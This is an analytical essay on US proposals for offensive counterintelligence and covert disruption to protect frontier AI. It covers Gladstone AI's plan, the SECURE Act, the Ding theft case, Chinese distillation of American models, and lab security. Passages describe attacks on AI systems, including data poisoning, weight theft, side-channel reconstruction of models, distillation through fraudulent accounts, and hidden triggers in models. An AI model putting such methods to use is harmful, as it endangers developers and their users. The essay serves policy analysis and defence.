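# Offensive Counterintelligence in AI National-Security Strategy: Methods, Law and Ethics

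## What offensive counterintelligence means and who proposes it for AI

Counterintelligence means identifying and countering spying, sabotage and similar activity by foreign powers. Much of it is defensive. Agencies vet staff, guard buildings and networks, and investigate people they suspect of working for another government. Offensive counterintelligence targets foreign intelligence services themselves by recruiting sources inside them, feeding them false information, or breaking up their operations before they succeed.

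Since 2025 a number of American analysts and legislators have called for more offensive counterintelligence. Some want it used to protect frontier AI (the most capable AI models at a given time and the work that produces them), arguing that no company can hold off a determined state by defence alone. A few extend the term to cover operations against a rival country's AI programme as well as its spies.

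### Two senses of one phrase

Counterintelligence differs from espionage, sabotage and covert action in its target, which is the other side's spies and saboteurs. Espionage is the secret collection of information that someone else wants to protect. Sabotage is deliberate damage to equipment, software or work in progress. Covert action is an American legal category for activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government's role stays hidden. An officer who bribes a Chinese engineer for chip designs is committing espionage, but one who uses the same method on a Chinese intelligence official to learn which American engineers the official has recruited is doing counterintelligence.

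Congress included the same idea in the National Security Act of 1947. The Act now defines counterintelligence as information and activities that "protect against" espionage, sabotage, assassination and other intelligence activities by foreign governments, organisations or persons, and against international terrorism.

In the strict sense, offensive counterintelligence means penetrating, deceiving or disrupting a foreign intelligence service. Suppose such a service breaks into an American lab and copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever has them run the model. Turning one of the officers responsible into a double agent, who appears to work for one service while another controls him, would be offensive counterintelligence, and so would wrecking the servers from which the service launched the break-in.

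Suppose the service passes the weights to a commercial AI company, and American operatives corrupt that company's training data or cut the power to its data centre. Some AI proposals also call this offensive counterintelligence, but a plainer name is covert disruption, meaning secret action to slow, degrade or damage a foreign AI programme. The company may never have employed a spy, and many versions of the idea would allow such action even if it had received nothing stolen.

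Some operations fall in between. If an American agency lets a foreign service steal a doctored set of weights, it has deceived a spy, but it may also have wasted months of a foreign lab's work. Most operations fall clearly on one side, though, and the label can decide who has to approve them. American law requires the president to approve a covert action in a written determination called a finding, but it exempts "traditional counterintelligence activities". The distinction also matters abroad, where deceiving a hostile service is ordinary statecraft, but damaging a civilian data centre may breach the rules on the use of force or on intervention in another state's affairs. An intelligence officer has chosen a job in which deception is an expected hazard, unlike a data-centre technician or the people in a hospital on the same power line.

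The two senses also need different arguments. Evidence that a foreign service is stealing American model weights is a reason to act against that service. To justify hindering research that the rival country is doing on its own, the United States would need a further claim about what the rival will do with the result.

### What there is to protect

Weights are the most obvious target, because a thief who copies them gets the result of training without paying for it. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an estimate that a single large training run cost as much as $400 million in 2024, and costs have risen since. Training methods include model architectures, data-processing techniques and the software around the model. They are harder to protect because much of this knowledge is in researchers' heads, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit, coerce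 or hire those researchers.

Data needs protection against corruption as much as against theft. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model behaves wrongly or performs worse. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres companies use to train and run their models, is exposed to sabotage and tampering in the supply chain.

Distillation is the training of one model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It can be done without a break-in, using only accounts and many queries. It fits the strict sense of offensive counterintelligence badly because, when a commercial developer does the copying, there may be no intelligence service to penetrate. Going "on the offensive" would then mean acting against a company.

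### Gladstone AI's national project

The most far-reaching proposal came in April 2025 from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that works on the national-security risks of AI. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they considered how the US government might build and secure a superintelligence, an AI system significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, veterans of state hacking campaigns, researchers and executives at leading AI labs, constitutional lawyers, data-centre builders and experts on export controls.

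They mostly identify these people by role, not name, so an outsider cannot judge how the group was chosen or how much its members disagreed. They report that every top-level operator they spoke to agreed on the central point, that a capability is unproven until someone has used it against a real adversary. Such interviews are good evidence of what practitioners believe but weaker evidence that the operations would work, particularly when many interviewees have made careers in offensive operations.

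Above all, Harris and Harris want a substantial American lead over China, and they give the project three tasks to secure it. The United States should actively delay China's progress towards superintelligence, protect its existing labs against theft, and advance its own research towards a superintelligence it can control. That research should wait until the labs are secure, since before then any American advance may reach China as well. They want to delay China because, they argue, nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control such a system. Faster American research may therefore not provide enough time, and the country would have to extend its lead "by any means necessary".

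Most of the explanation of how it would do so is missing from the public version. Several lines of asterisks follow the passage on delaying China, and more cover the description of what Harris and Harris call AI-powered "denial capabilities", a key objective of the project. According to a note on the cover, they randomised the length of the redacted text, so readers cannot estimate how much they removed. The legible text describes these plans only in general terms. They want to degrade and disrupt Chinese AI projects, and possibly those of other adversaries; to use new AI capabilities in offensive activities as they appear; and to use intelligence collected from adversaries to guide which capabilities the project develops next. They also suggest that the approach of superintelligence could set off power struggles inside the Chinese Communist Party, which America might exploit to disrupt the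 party's control over AI development.

Harris and Harris make the fullest public case for offensive counterintelligence in their closing section, on security, espionage and counterintelligence. They start close to the strict sense of the term, writing that ordinary security alone cannot protect a national project, so the project needs an offensive counterintelligence team that constantly looks for internal and external threats and operates against them. Two paragraphs later, they write that a "big part" of the project consists of degrading rival AI capabilities and projects, and by the end of the section they want the data centre tied from the outset to an "offensive counterintelligence motion" aimed at disrupting rival projects. They argue for the two activities together, but the failure of fortress-style security supports operating against threats to the project much better than it supports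 disrupting rivals.

Another argument in the section partly connects the two. Harris and Harris point out that even a perfectly sealed data centre would not keep a model's weights safe, because an adversary could destroy the building. The Americans would then have to either stop work or move it to a less secure site, where the adversary could steal the weights. In a race, therefore, protection against theft also requires protection against destruction. They add, crediting the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, that the dilemma disappears if neither side is racing. If two powers want only to keep each other from superintelligence, destroying a data centre halts progress, but the weights can survive in storage. Hendrycks co-authored the thesis of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which holds that great powers will deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

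Harris and Harris concede that disruption risks escalation, but they argue that the present course does too. They expect that as an American company neared superintelligence, China would steal its model, sabotage its infrastructure and finish developing superintelligence itself. They largely dismiss cooperation, reporting that no national-security professional they consulted took the idea seriously, but they want the project to support technology for verifying an agreement in case one becomes possible later.

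Much of the section is about protecting data centres, despite its talk of offence. Harris and Harris want new data centres built on remote sites, with cleared contractors, supply chains as secure as those for fighter jets, and shielding against attackers who read computers' electromagnetic emissions. They describe an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months, and say a few hundred thousand dollars of work would prevent it. These measures require no operations abroad, and a government could adopt them while rejecting the rest of the proposals.

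They suggest the Department of Energy as the most likely overseer, with support from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Oversight would borrow from the nuclear chain of command, including its practice of delegating some urgent decisions. They expect that cyber operators or national-security leaders would have to make some decisions quickly and with as few detectable signs as possible, though the project could define those decisions narrowly.

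### The SECURE Act and what became of it

In Congress, the push for offensive counterintelligence came instead from long-standing complaints about how the US government organises its spy-catching. It took the form of Title III of H.R. 5167, the House bill to authorise intelligence activities for fiscal 2026. Representative Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, championed the title, which was called the Strategic Enhancement of Counterintelligence and Unifying Reform Efforts (SECURE) Act. The committee approved the bill on 10 September 2025 and reported it to the full House on 28 November.

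An amendment printed in the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have inserted the words "deter, disrupt, investigate, exploit, or" before "protect against" in the statutory definition of counterintelligence. As a statement of purpose, it puts disruption on the same footing as protection. Agencies already do all of these things to some degree, and how much the new verbs would have changed the law is a separate question.

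The title would also have replaced the existing National Counterintelligence and Security Center with a stronger National Counterintelligence Center, inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its director, whom the Senate would confirm, would have gained the power to:

- carry out counterintelligence activities directly, or order any intelligence agency to carry them out;
- forbid an agency to proceed with an activity until the director concurred;
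- see all counterintelligence information that the agencies hold, including investigative and operational files;
- receive prompt notice of every counterintelligence investigation an agency opened and every arrest it intended to make in one.

The centre's duties included "countering, denying, disrupting, and degrading intelligence operations by foreign entities", deceiving those entities about their own effectiveness, and writing doctrine, certification rules and tradecraft standards for "offensive counterintelligence activities". Congress would have received quarterly briefings on the work of an interagency task force, and notice within 30 days when the task force identified a significant vulnerability or a significant outcome of an operation.

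All of this is offensive counterintelligence in the strict sense. The duties concern what foreign intelligence services do, and Title III mentions neither AI nor any foreign technology programme. The AI provisions elsewhere in the bill were protective, such as a security playbook and a ban on software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on intelligence systems. The SECURE Act therefore does not show congressional support for disrupting Chinese AI development.

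Supporters of the SECURE Act argued that US counterintelligence was disorganised. In the House Intelligence Committee's collection of endorsements, *What They Are Saying* (2025), former Army intelligence officer David Turner described the current system as fragmented and reactive, with overlapping agencies and no single commander. An October 2025 newspaper column, *The SECURE Act empowers US counterintelligence to go on offense*, presented the bill as a remedy for years of theft of technology and military information.

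The FBI, which would have lost the most independence, told Congress in a letter that month that it "strongly" opposed the plan, according to Political Wire's *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence* (2025), which summarised a New York Times report. Much of the dispute was about who would be in charge, since the new centre would have answered to Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. But the bureau also had a fair objection to the drafting. According to the news report *FBI slams House proposal to grant Tulsi Gabbard leading role on counterintelligence*, the letter complained that the bill let the new director approve counterintelligence "activities" without defining the term, and asked whether a prosecution would count. The committee's text does preserve the Attorney General's power to prosecute, but the same section has no matching protection for investigations.

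Congressional aides said at the time that the Senate's version of the bill did not shift counterintelligence authority to Gabbard's office. The Senate's position prevailed when Congress folded the intelligence bill into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. The Act kept the DeepSeek ban, but its intelligence division contains no SECURE Act title, no new counterintelligence centre and no section changing the definition. Congress instead repealed the Director of National Intelligence's authority to set up new national intelligence centres, ordered a plan for the right size of the director's office, and closed the existing centre for counterproliferation and biosecurity.

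The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, which contains the negotiators' notes on the law, also gives only defensive instructions on counterintelligence. It calls for better support for the Treasury's networks, assessments of the threat to NASA and commercial spaceports, and reporting rules for Energy Department staff who travel to risky countries. However, the law also has a classified annex, which could contain instructions about particular operations.

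The House Intelligence Committee has scaled back its public ambitions for fiscal 2027. When it announced its bill for that year, it promised "iterative progress" on the country's ability to deter, detect and disrupt foreign intelligence services operating in the United States, along with better training, stronger "disruption capabilities" and clearer accounting for FBI counterintelligence spending. The bill would give the existing National Counterintelligence and Security Center a larger role with state and local partners. The announcement does not mention a replacement, which suggests that Crawford's committee has shelved the new centre, at least for now. The bill would also write the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center into law and expand its role. The Senate's separate bill, S. 4615, came out of committee on 20 May 2026, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization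 Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records.

### Offence as a slogan and as a contingency

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, took up the language of offence in April 2026. In the institute's brief, Mahmood describes a coordinated Chinese campaign of distillation, theft and sabotage and declares that the US government "must go on offense to counter and deter this campaign". The brief then recommends five things:

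1. Congress could direct agencies to develop best practices against distillation and to share threat information with industry, perhaps under the NSA's AI Security Center.
2. Congress could pass a law forbidding AI companies to fire or punish employees who report security vulnerabilities through approved channels.
3. Congress could have the Pentagon impose minimum security standards on all AI developers, including those with no military contracts.
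4. The NSA could work with companies to simulate data poisoning and other sabotage against them.
5. The Director of National Intelligence could commission a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI, or Congress could require one.

None of these is an offensive operation. The NSA would attack American companies, with their cooperation, to find weaknesses. The intelligence estimate would establish how far the Chinese state supports theft and sabotage, how much capability each kind of theft yields, and what China's leaders intend. Companies already degrade or falsify, on their own initiative, the answers they give to users they suspect of distillation, and this is the nearest thing to offence in the brief. It resembles the old counterintelligence practice of letting a thief steal something false, but Mahmood describes it as a defence and asks the government only to help companies do it better.

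David Feith's 2026 House testimony, *New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, has a similar balance, without the slogan. It opens with alarming scenarios, including one in which Chinese-made equipment in American data centres destabilises the power grid across 20 states and another in which Chinese forces use a frontier model stolen from an American lab. The remedy he proposes is mainly defensive. The "map" is a new picture of where sensitive technology is now held and who needs protecting.

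The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more guarded in tone than Gladstone AI but contemplates equally drastic action. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, is by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches human level on a wide variety of tasks. He assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already here, and examines what Washington and Beijing would do.

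Two of its nine recommendations concern offensive operations. One is to hold an exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The exercise is the one that drew attention. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, put attacks on Chinese data centres in the headline, and Stokes does think the government should be ready to consider strikes, among other measures. But the recommendation is to rehearse the decision, not to intervene. At an online event, Stokes urged the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such a step.

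Neither recommendation is strictly counterintelligence. Stealing a Chinese model would be espionage, and stopping its development would be covert disruption or, if the United States used missiles, open force. The paper also contains reasons for hesitation. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. In this account, China's AI community is not yet organised around AGI as Silicon Valley is, and may never be. AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, in which case no president could be sure whether the time to intervene was near, had come or had passed. The paper also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

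The analysts nearly agree on the need to track China's AI programme. Harris and Harris call better intelligence on Chinese AI a top priority, partly because it might let the United States choose not to build superintelligence at all. Mahmood wants the formal estimate, and Stokes wants technical indicators. They are all asking the government to find out how advanced China's programme is and where it is heading, which the government would need to know before judging whether disrupting the programme was worth the risk.

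## Theft of American AI work and the limits of defence

The case for offensive counterintelligence rests on the claims that foreign powers, above all China, are already stealing American AI work and that the labs cannot stop them by defending themselves. The evidence for the first claim varies in strength. The best-documented theft was by an engineer who faced a criminal trial, but prosecutors failed to tie him to the Chinese state. AI companies have also published figures on large-scale copying of their models by Chinese developers. The most serious allegation is that foreign spies regularly steal the weights of frontier models, but the public evidence for it is mostly the beliefs of anonymous insiders.

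### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He wrote software that helped the chips in Google's data centres run AI work efficiently, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began uploading those designs to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. He copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him evade immediate detection.

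Prosecutors first alleged the theft of more than 500 files. They raised the figure to more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, and at trial they presented evidence of more than 2,000 stolen pages. The material described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on purchased graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The charges did not cover any model's weights. Whoever received the files would still have had to build a data centre and train a model.

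Meanwhile, Ding had become involved with two other companies and did not tell Google about either. In June 2022 a young Chinese company called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google had sensible safeguards. It logged file transfers, restricted the most sensitive material to staff who needed it, and limited network access for employees travelling to China. Its systems also raised an alert if an employee's badge and network address appeared in different places. Ding evaded that check in December 2023 by having a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

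That month the monitoring did catch a new upload. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December, The Wire China reports, Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, where he had pitched his company to investors as its chief executive. Staff then searched his past network activity, and only then found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home in January, shortly before he was due to fly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

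Google therefore held the records that exposed Ding, some for 19 months, but had not connected them to his two undisclosed jobs. A closer review after the December upload would probably have found the rest.

A federal jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a crime that requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not show the required intent or knowledge, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

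Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. They also argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. His lawyer answered that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). Chhabria called it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026). He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

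Ding received a sentence of a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count had carried up to ten years in prison. In October, while he was appealing against his conviction, the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The government can impose sanctions without proving its case to a jury, so they do not establish the missing link to Beijing.

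Advocates of a tougher policy have overstated the case. Mahmood writes that the jury convicted Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers, but the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict doesn't mention any. Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, cites the espionage conviction that Chhabria has since thrown out.

The case of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, is a better example of state direction. Mahmood recounts that between about 2013 and 2018, Xu recruited people inside American and French aviation companies and coordinated hacking of related firms. A jury convicted him in 2021. China's services have therefore run the kind of operation American officials fear at AI labs, and it would be surprising if they had ignored the labs, though this is an inference from another industry. Ding's case is a poor argument for penetrating Chinese intelligence,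 because if no Chinese service was directing him, a source inside one might never have heard of him.

### Copying by distillation

Anthropic reported in 2026 that at least three of the largest Chinese developers had run major campaigns to train their own models on answers from its Claude models. According to figures Mahmood cites, the campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers would reach, so a company checking accounts one by one could easily miss the pattern.

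OpenAI, Google and xAI have also reported campaigns against their models. In April 2026, according to Feith, the White House said it had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distil American models on an industrial scale. The similar scale lends Anthropic's account some support, though the White House may have relied partly on what the companies told it.

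This is stronger evidence than rumour, since the companies can see who is querying their models and how. But outsiders cannot inspect the account records and have to trust the companies' judgement about who was behind the accounts. The companies also have a commercial interest, because cheap Chinese models compete with theirs.

Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers, but we cannot determine how much from a count of exchanges or from the timing of model releases alone. Mahmood argues that it helped a great deal, because the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a fairly steady few months since early 2025. He thinks a cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation does. But we would also expect a steady lag if Chinese developers were learning from published research, hiring experienced people and acquiring smuggled chips,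 all of which they do.

The dispute over DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, depends on similar evidence. A House select committee concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models. One clue was that an earlier DeepSeek model often identified itself as ChatGPT. A model can also learn to do this from ChatGPT answers posted on the open web. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation in 2025, saying that its training data included such pages and that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs.

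The law would be in dispute even if the facts were agreed. At a House subcommittee hearing in May 2025, the chairman, Darrell Issa, said DeepSeek had clearly taken models from OpenAI. The senior Democrat, Hank Johnson, reported the narrower charge that DeepSeek had at least violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both statements are in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025).

In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that he was not certain whether adversarial distillation violated the main federal law on hacking, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the statute on economic espionage. Senators had introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act that month. Lohn thought the bill might help make the practice explicitly illicit, but that it might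 not deter model theft.

Some in the industry reject the premise. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called distillation "fundamental to intelligence" after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI firms with sanctions, according to IIPLA's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions*. Huang is not neutral, because his company sells chips to AI developers, but distillation does have ordinary uses, such as making a small, cheap model from a company's own large one. The American companies object to rivals doing it without permission and under false identities.

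The developers Anthropic accused are commercial firms, and its published figures do not show that a Chinese ministry or intelligence service directed them. Mahmood believes the Communist Party backs the copying, but the intelligence estimate he wants would have to establish how much, which suggests the extent of the Party's support is still an open question.

### Break-ins and the claim that every lab is penetrated

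Hackers have tried to get into American labs. OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a Chinese group, had targeted it since at least 2024 with spear phishing, which uses fraudulent messages tailored to particular people. In 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported phishing of AI policy experts, who may know Washington's plans but are unlikely to have access to model weights.

Neither report establishes that anyone broke into a lab, but at least one intrusion has been confirmed. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

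Some analysts go much further and claim that foreign services have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. This claim rests largely on the Harrises' interviews for Gladstone AI. Researchers told them of a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. Insiders also reportedly believed that foreign states regularly stole frontier weights. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), a political scientist's case for much stricter rules, repeats the conclusion of their report in softer terms, saying that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to critical intellectual property, including model weights.

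There is technical evidence that such theft is possible. The Gladstone report describes an attack that reconstructs the architecture of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it, and stronger attacks that use electromagnetic signals, sound or vibration. It also documents the labs' dependence on Chinese-made parts, which could contain hidden means of access. These findings establish weaknesses, but for evidence that theft has occurred, the report relies on the suspicions of people who may know much more about their own company's security than about what a foreign service has done.

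More direct evidence might be a published forensic account from a lab or agency, naming the company, the date and what the intruder took. It might also be criminal charges against an intelligence officer, as in Xu's case, or the discovery of a copy of an American model's weights on a foreign developer's machines. Mahmood, Arnold and Feith all argue that the threat is severe, but none of them cites such a case involving frontier weights.

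That silence is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. A competent service hides its successes, and intelligence agencies that discover a theft may keep quiet to protect their sources. Labs also have reasons to say nothing, and according to Mahmood, security staff at AI companies report that employers discourage them from telling policymakers about major vulnerabilities. Some foreign service has probably penetrated at least one American lab, given China's long record of stealing from technology companies. The public record does not support the stronger claim that foreign services have penetrated all the labs or regularly steal their weights.

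China's government has consistently denied sponsoring the theft of commercial secrets. In 2015 Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama reached an agreement on economic espionage. Lohn remembers optimism at the time that hackers would leave corporate intellectual property alone, but he hears less of that optimism now.

He also does not think China simply wants whatever American labs have. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap, freely available models as widely as possible. Its government blocks American AI services and has steered firms away from buying American chips. It fears dependence on technology that a rival could cut off and knows that developers can build their own worldview, or even hidden triggers, into a model. This makes a stolen American model less attractive as the basis for a national industry.

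A stolen model would be more attractive as a weapon, because the leading models had begun to offer a real advantage in hacking by the time Lohn testified in April 2026. Anthropic was withholding one of them, Mythos, from the public, and Lohn said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies had also accumulated thousands of newly discovered flaws in other people's software, and a hostile intelligence service might want the list of flaws as much as the model that found them.

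### What the labs can do for themselves

The labs could still improve their security a great deal. In *After Mythos*, a set of proposals for the White House, Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as to states. Theirs is a broad expert judgement that does not rate individual labs. It still matters to the argument for offence, because a company that criminals could rob has not reached the limits of defence.

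Lohn observes that most major past intrusions resulted from basic lapses such as default passwords, unencrypted data and logins that required only a password. Fixing these takes more discipline than ingenuity, and AI can help by searching a network for weaknesses and guiding staff through the repairs. AI also helps attackers. Network defence usually has several layers, in the expectation that an intruder who gets through one will fail at another. Lohn warns that this approach breaks down against an AI system that keeps probing and learns where the weaknesses are. In one case, a Chinese attacker combined about twenty AI models to run a series of real attacks, using ordinary techniques but trying a great many of them.

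Insiders are a different problem because a lab has to let researchers see their own work. It can divide that work so that fewer people see all of it, and it can prevent any one person from copying model weights alone. Vetting would help find undisclosed jobs and foreign ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with "basically no background-checking". Arnold would require government clearance and continuing security training for people who work on the highest-risk models, and leave low-risk models unregulated.

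Vetting that treats every Chinese-born researcher as a suspect would be unjust and would drive away people the labs need. Lohn instead proposes a visa policy and a climate that keep foreign talent in the United States. No security system can stop a researcher from taking what she has learned to a better-paid job in China, which may involve no theft.

Better data centres will take longer because, as Arnold points out, secure buildings and supply chains take years to establish, while AI models advance within months. Rosen and Covino want faster work on standards for high-security AI data centres, and on hardware that resists tampering and protects data while a chip is processing it. They also propose a small pilot to test whether advanced protections are feasible and what they would cost, which suggests that the cost is still uncertain. Some individual repairs are cheap, like the one the Harrises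 describe, but keeping out a determined state would cost more.

Feith lists other defences against distillation, including stronger identity checks, limits on how fast an account can query a model, quick removal of offenders, and detection of coordinated activity that reaches the model through resellers. Some companies also corrupt the answers they give to suspected copiers. All these measures burden honest customers, and companies such as OpenAI worry about disrupting permitted use. A lab can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it cannot be certain that no rival will learn from its model's answers while it sells them to the world.

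### What they need from the government

Feith argues that no private company can match the capabilities and intelligence of a hostile state. A lab cannot tap a foreign service's communications to learn which employee the service is trying to recruit. It has no power to investigate a supplier in another country, and it cannot defend a building against a military attack. It also lacks the incentive to spend as much on security as the country might want, because it would bear only part of the damage from a theft that harmed national security.

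These are good reasons for the government to help the labs defend themselves, but they less clearly justify attacking anyone, because the government still has many defensive options left to try. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier labs and their data centres to help detect intrusions. Sharing intelligence would be particularly useful against distillation, because each company sees only the accounts on its own service and a copier can move between services.

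Lohn would go further and make some security measures compulsory. He argues that laws in California and New York make only general demands on AI developers, and that a federal rule could be more specific while sparing small firms, for example by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Congress would not act, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) might be able to issue directives, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. But CISA has lost staff to layoffs, and a mandate from an agency that cannot check compliance would achieve little. The defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered a framework of security standards for AI, but Mahmood notes that it sets no deadline for implementing them and covers only direct military contractors.

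Former officials warned the House Intelligence Committee about this gap on 21 July 2026, at a hearing described in Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, would now be looking at frontier AI companies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought AI could help detect human spies. In Defense One's account, the witnesses cited no new case of theft. Defense One adds that the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one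 it ordered for quantum technology.

Feith, testifying to the same committee separately, set out five priorities:

1. The intelligence agencies should lead a formal effort to identify private companies whose technology has become strategically important, and to learn how China is trying to acquire it.
2. The government and the frontier labs should agree on a lasting security compact. The government would supply classified threat intelligence, help with vetting and support during incidents, and the labs would meet serious standards for access and monitoring.
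3. The government should protect the land around sensitive sites more strongly and treat large data centres as critical parts of the power grid.
4. It should protect the American lead in compute by stopping China from buying, renting, smuggling or stealing its way to advanced chips, or acquiring the machines to make them.
5. The United States and its allies should rebuild their capacity to make critical hardware, since bans on Chinese equipment will fail if there is nothing to replace it.

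The compact addresses the theft of AI work most directly. Its value would depend on details Feith leaves open, such as who would inspect the labs and what would happen to a lab that fell short.

His fourth priority offers some protection even after a successful theft. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei may produce only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A Chinese developer with stolen weights would still need chips to serve the model to millions of users or to train its successor, so a shortage makes the theft less valuable. The shortage would be a much smaller obstacle to an intelligence service that wanted the model for a few hacking operations.

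## Penetrating and deceiving foreign intelligence services

A lab that relies on defence usually learns that a foreign intelligence service is targeting it only when an attack begins. An agency with a source inside that service might know months earlier which company the service has chosen and whom it hopes to recruit, and might even influence what the service steals. Such work is offensive counterintelligence in the strict sense, and much of it may fall within the American exemption for traditional counterintelligence.

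Two operations from the last century are usually cited as evidence that penetrating and deceiving a foreign intelligence service can work. Britain controlled the German spies on its soil for most of the Second World War, and in the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union steal defective technology. The evidence for the British success is much stronger.

### How an operation works

A service that sends out spies has to tell them what to look for, so the questions it gives them reveal some of its plans. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, notes that an enemy planning to invade south-west England would not ask many questions about the defences of the south-east. Similarly, questions about a data centre's cooling system would suggest a different plan from questions about a researcher's debts. To see the questions, an agency has to intercept the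 service's messages or control someone who receives them.

That person may be a penetration, meaning an officer of the foreign service who secretly reports to the other side, or a double agent. Begoum writes in *Observations on the Double Agent*, a once-secret CIA article from the early 1960s, that double agents usually begin as volunteers or as enemy agents whom a service has caught and pressed into working for it. Those who were caught seldom change their loyalties, and many of these cases are a waste of time. A service can also send someone to the other side with a false offer to defect. In a subtler version, which Begoum calls a "stake-out", it recruits people whose jobs would attract the foreign service and waits for that service to approach them.

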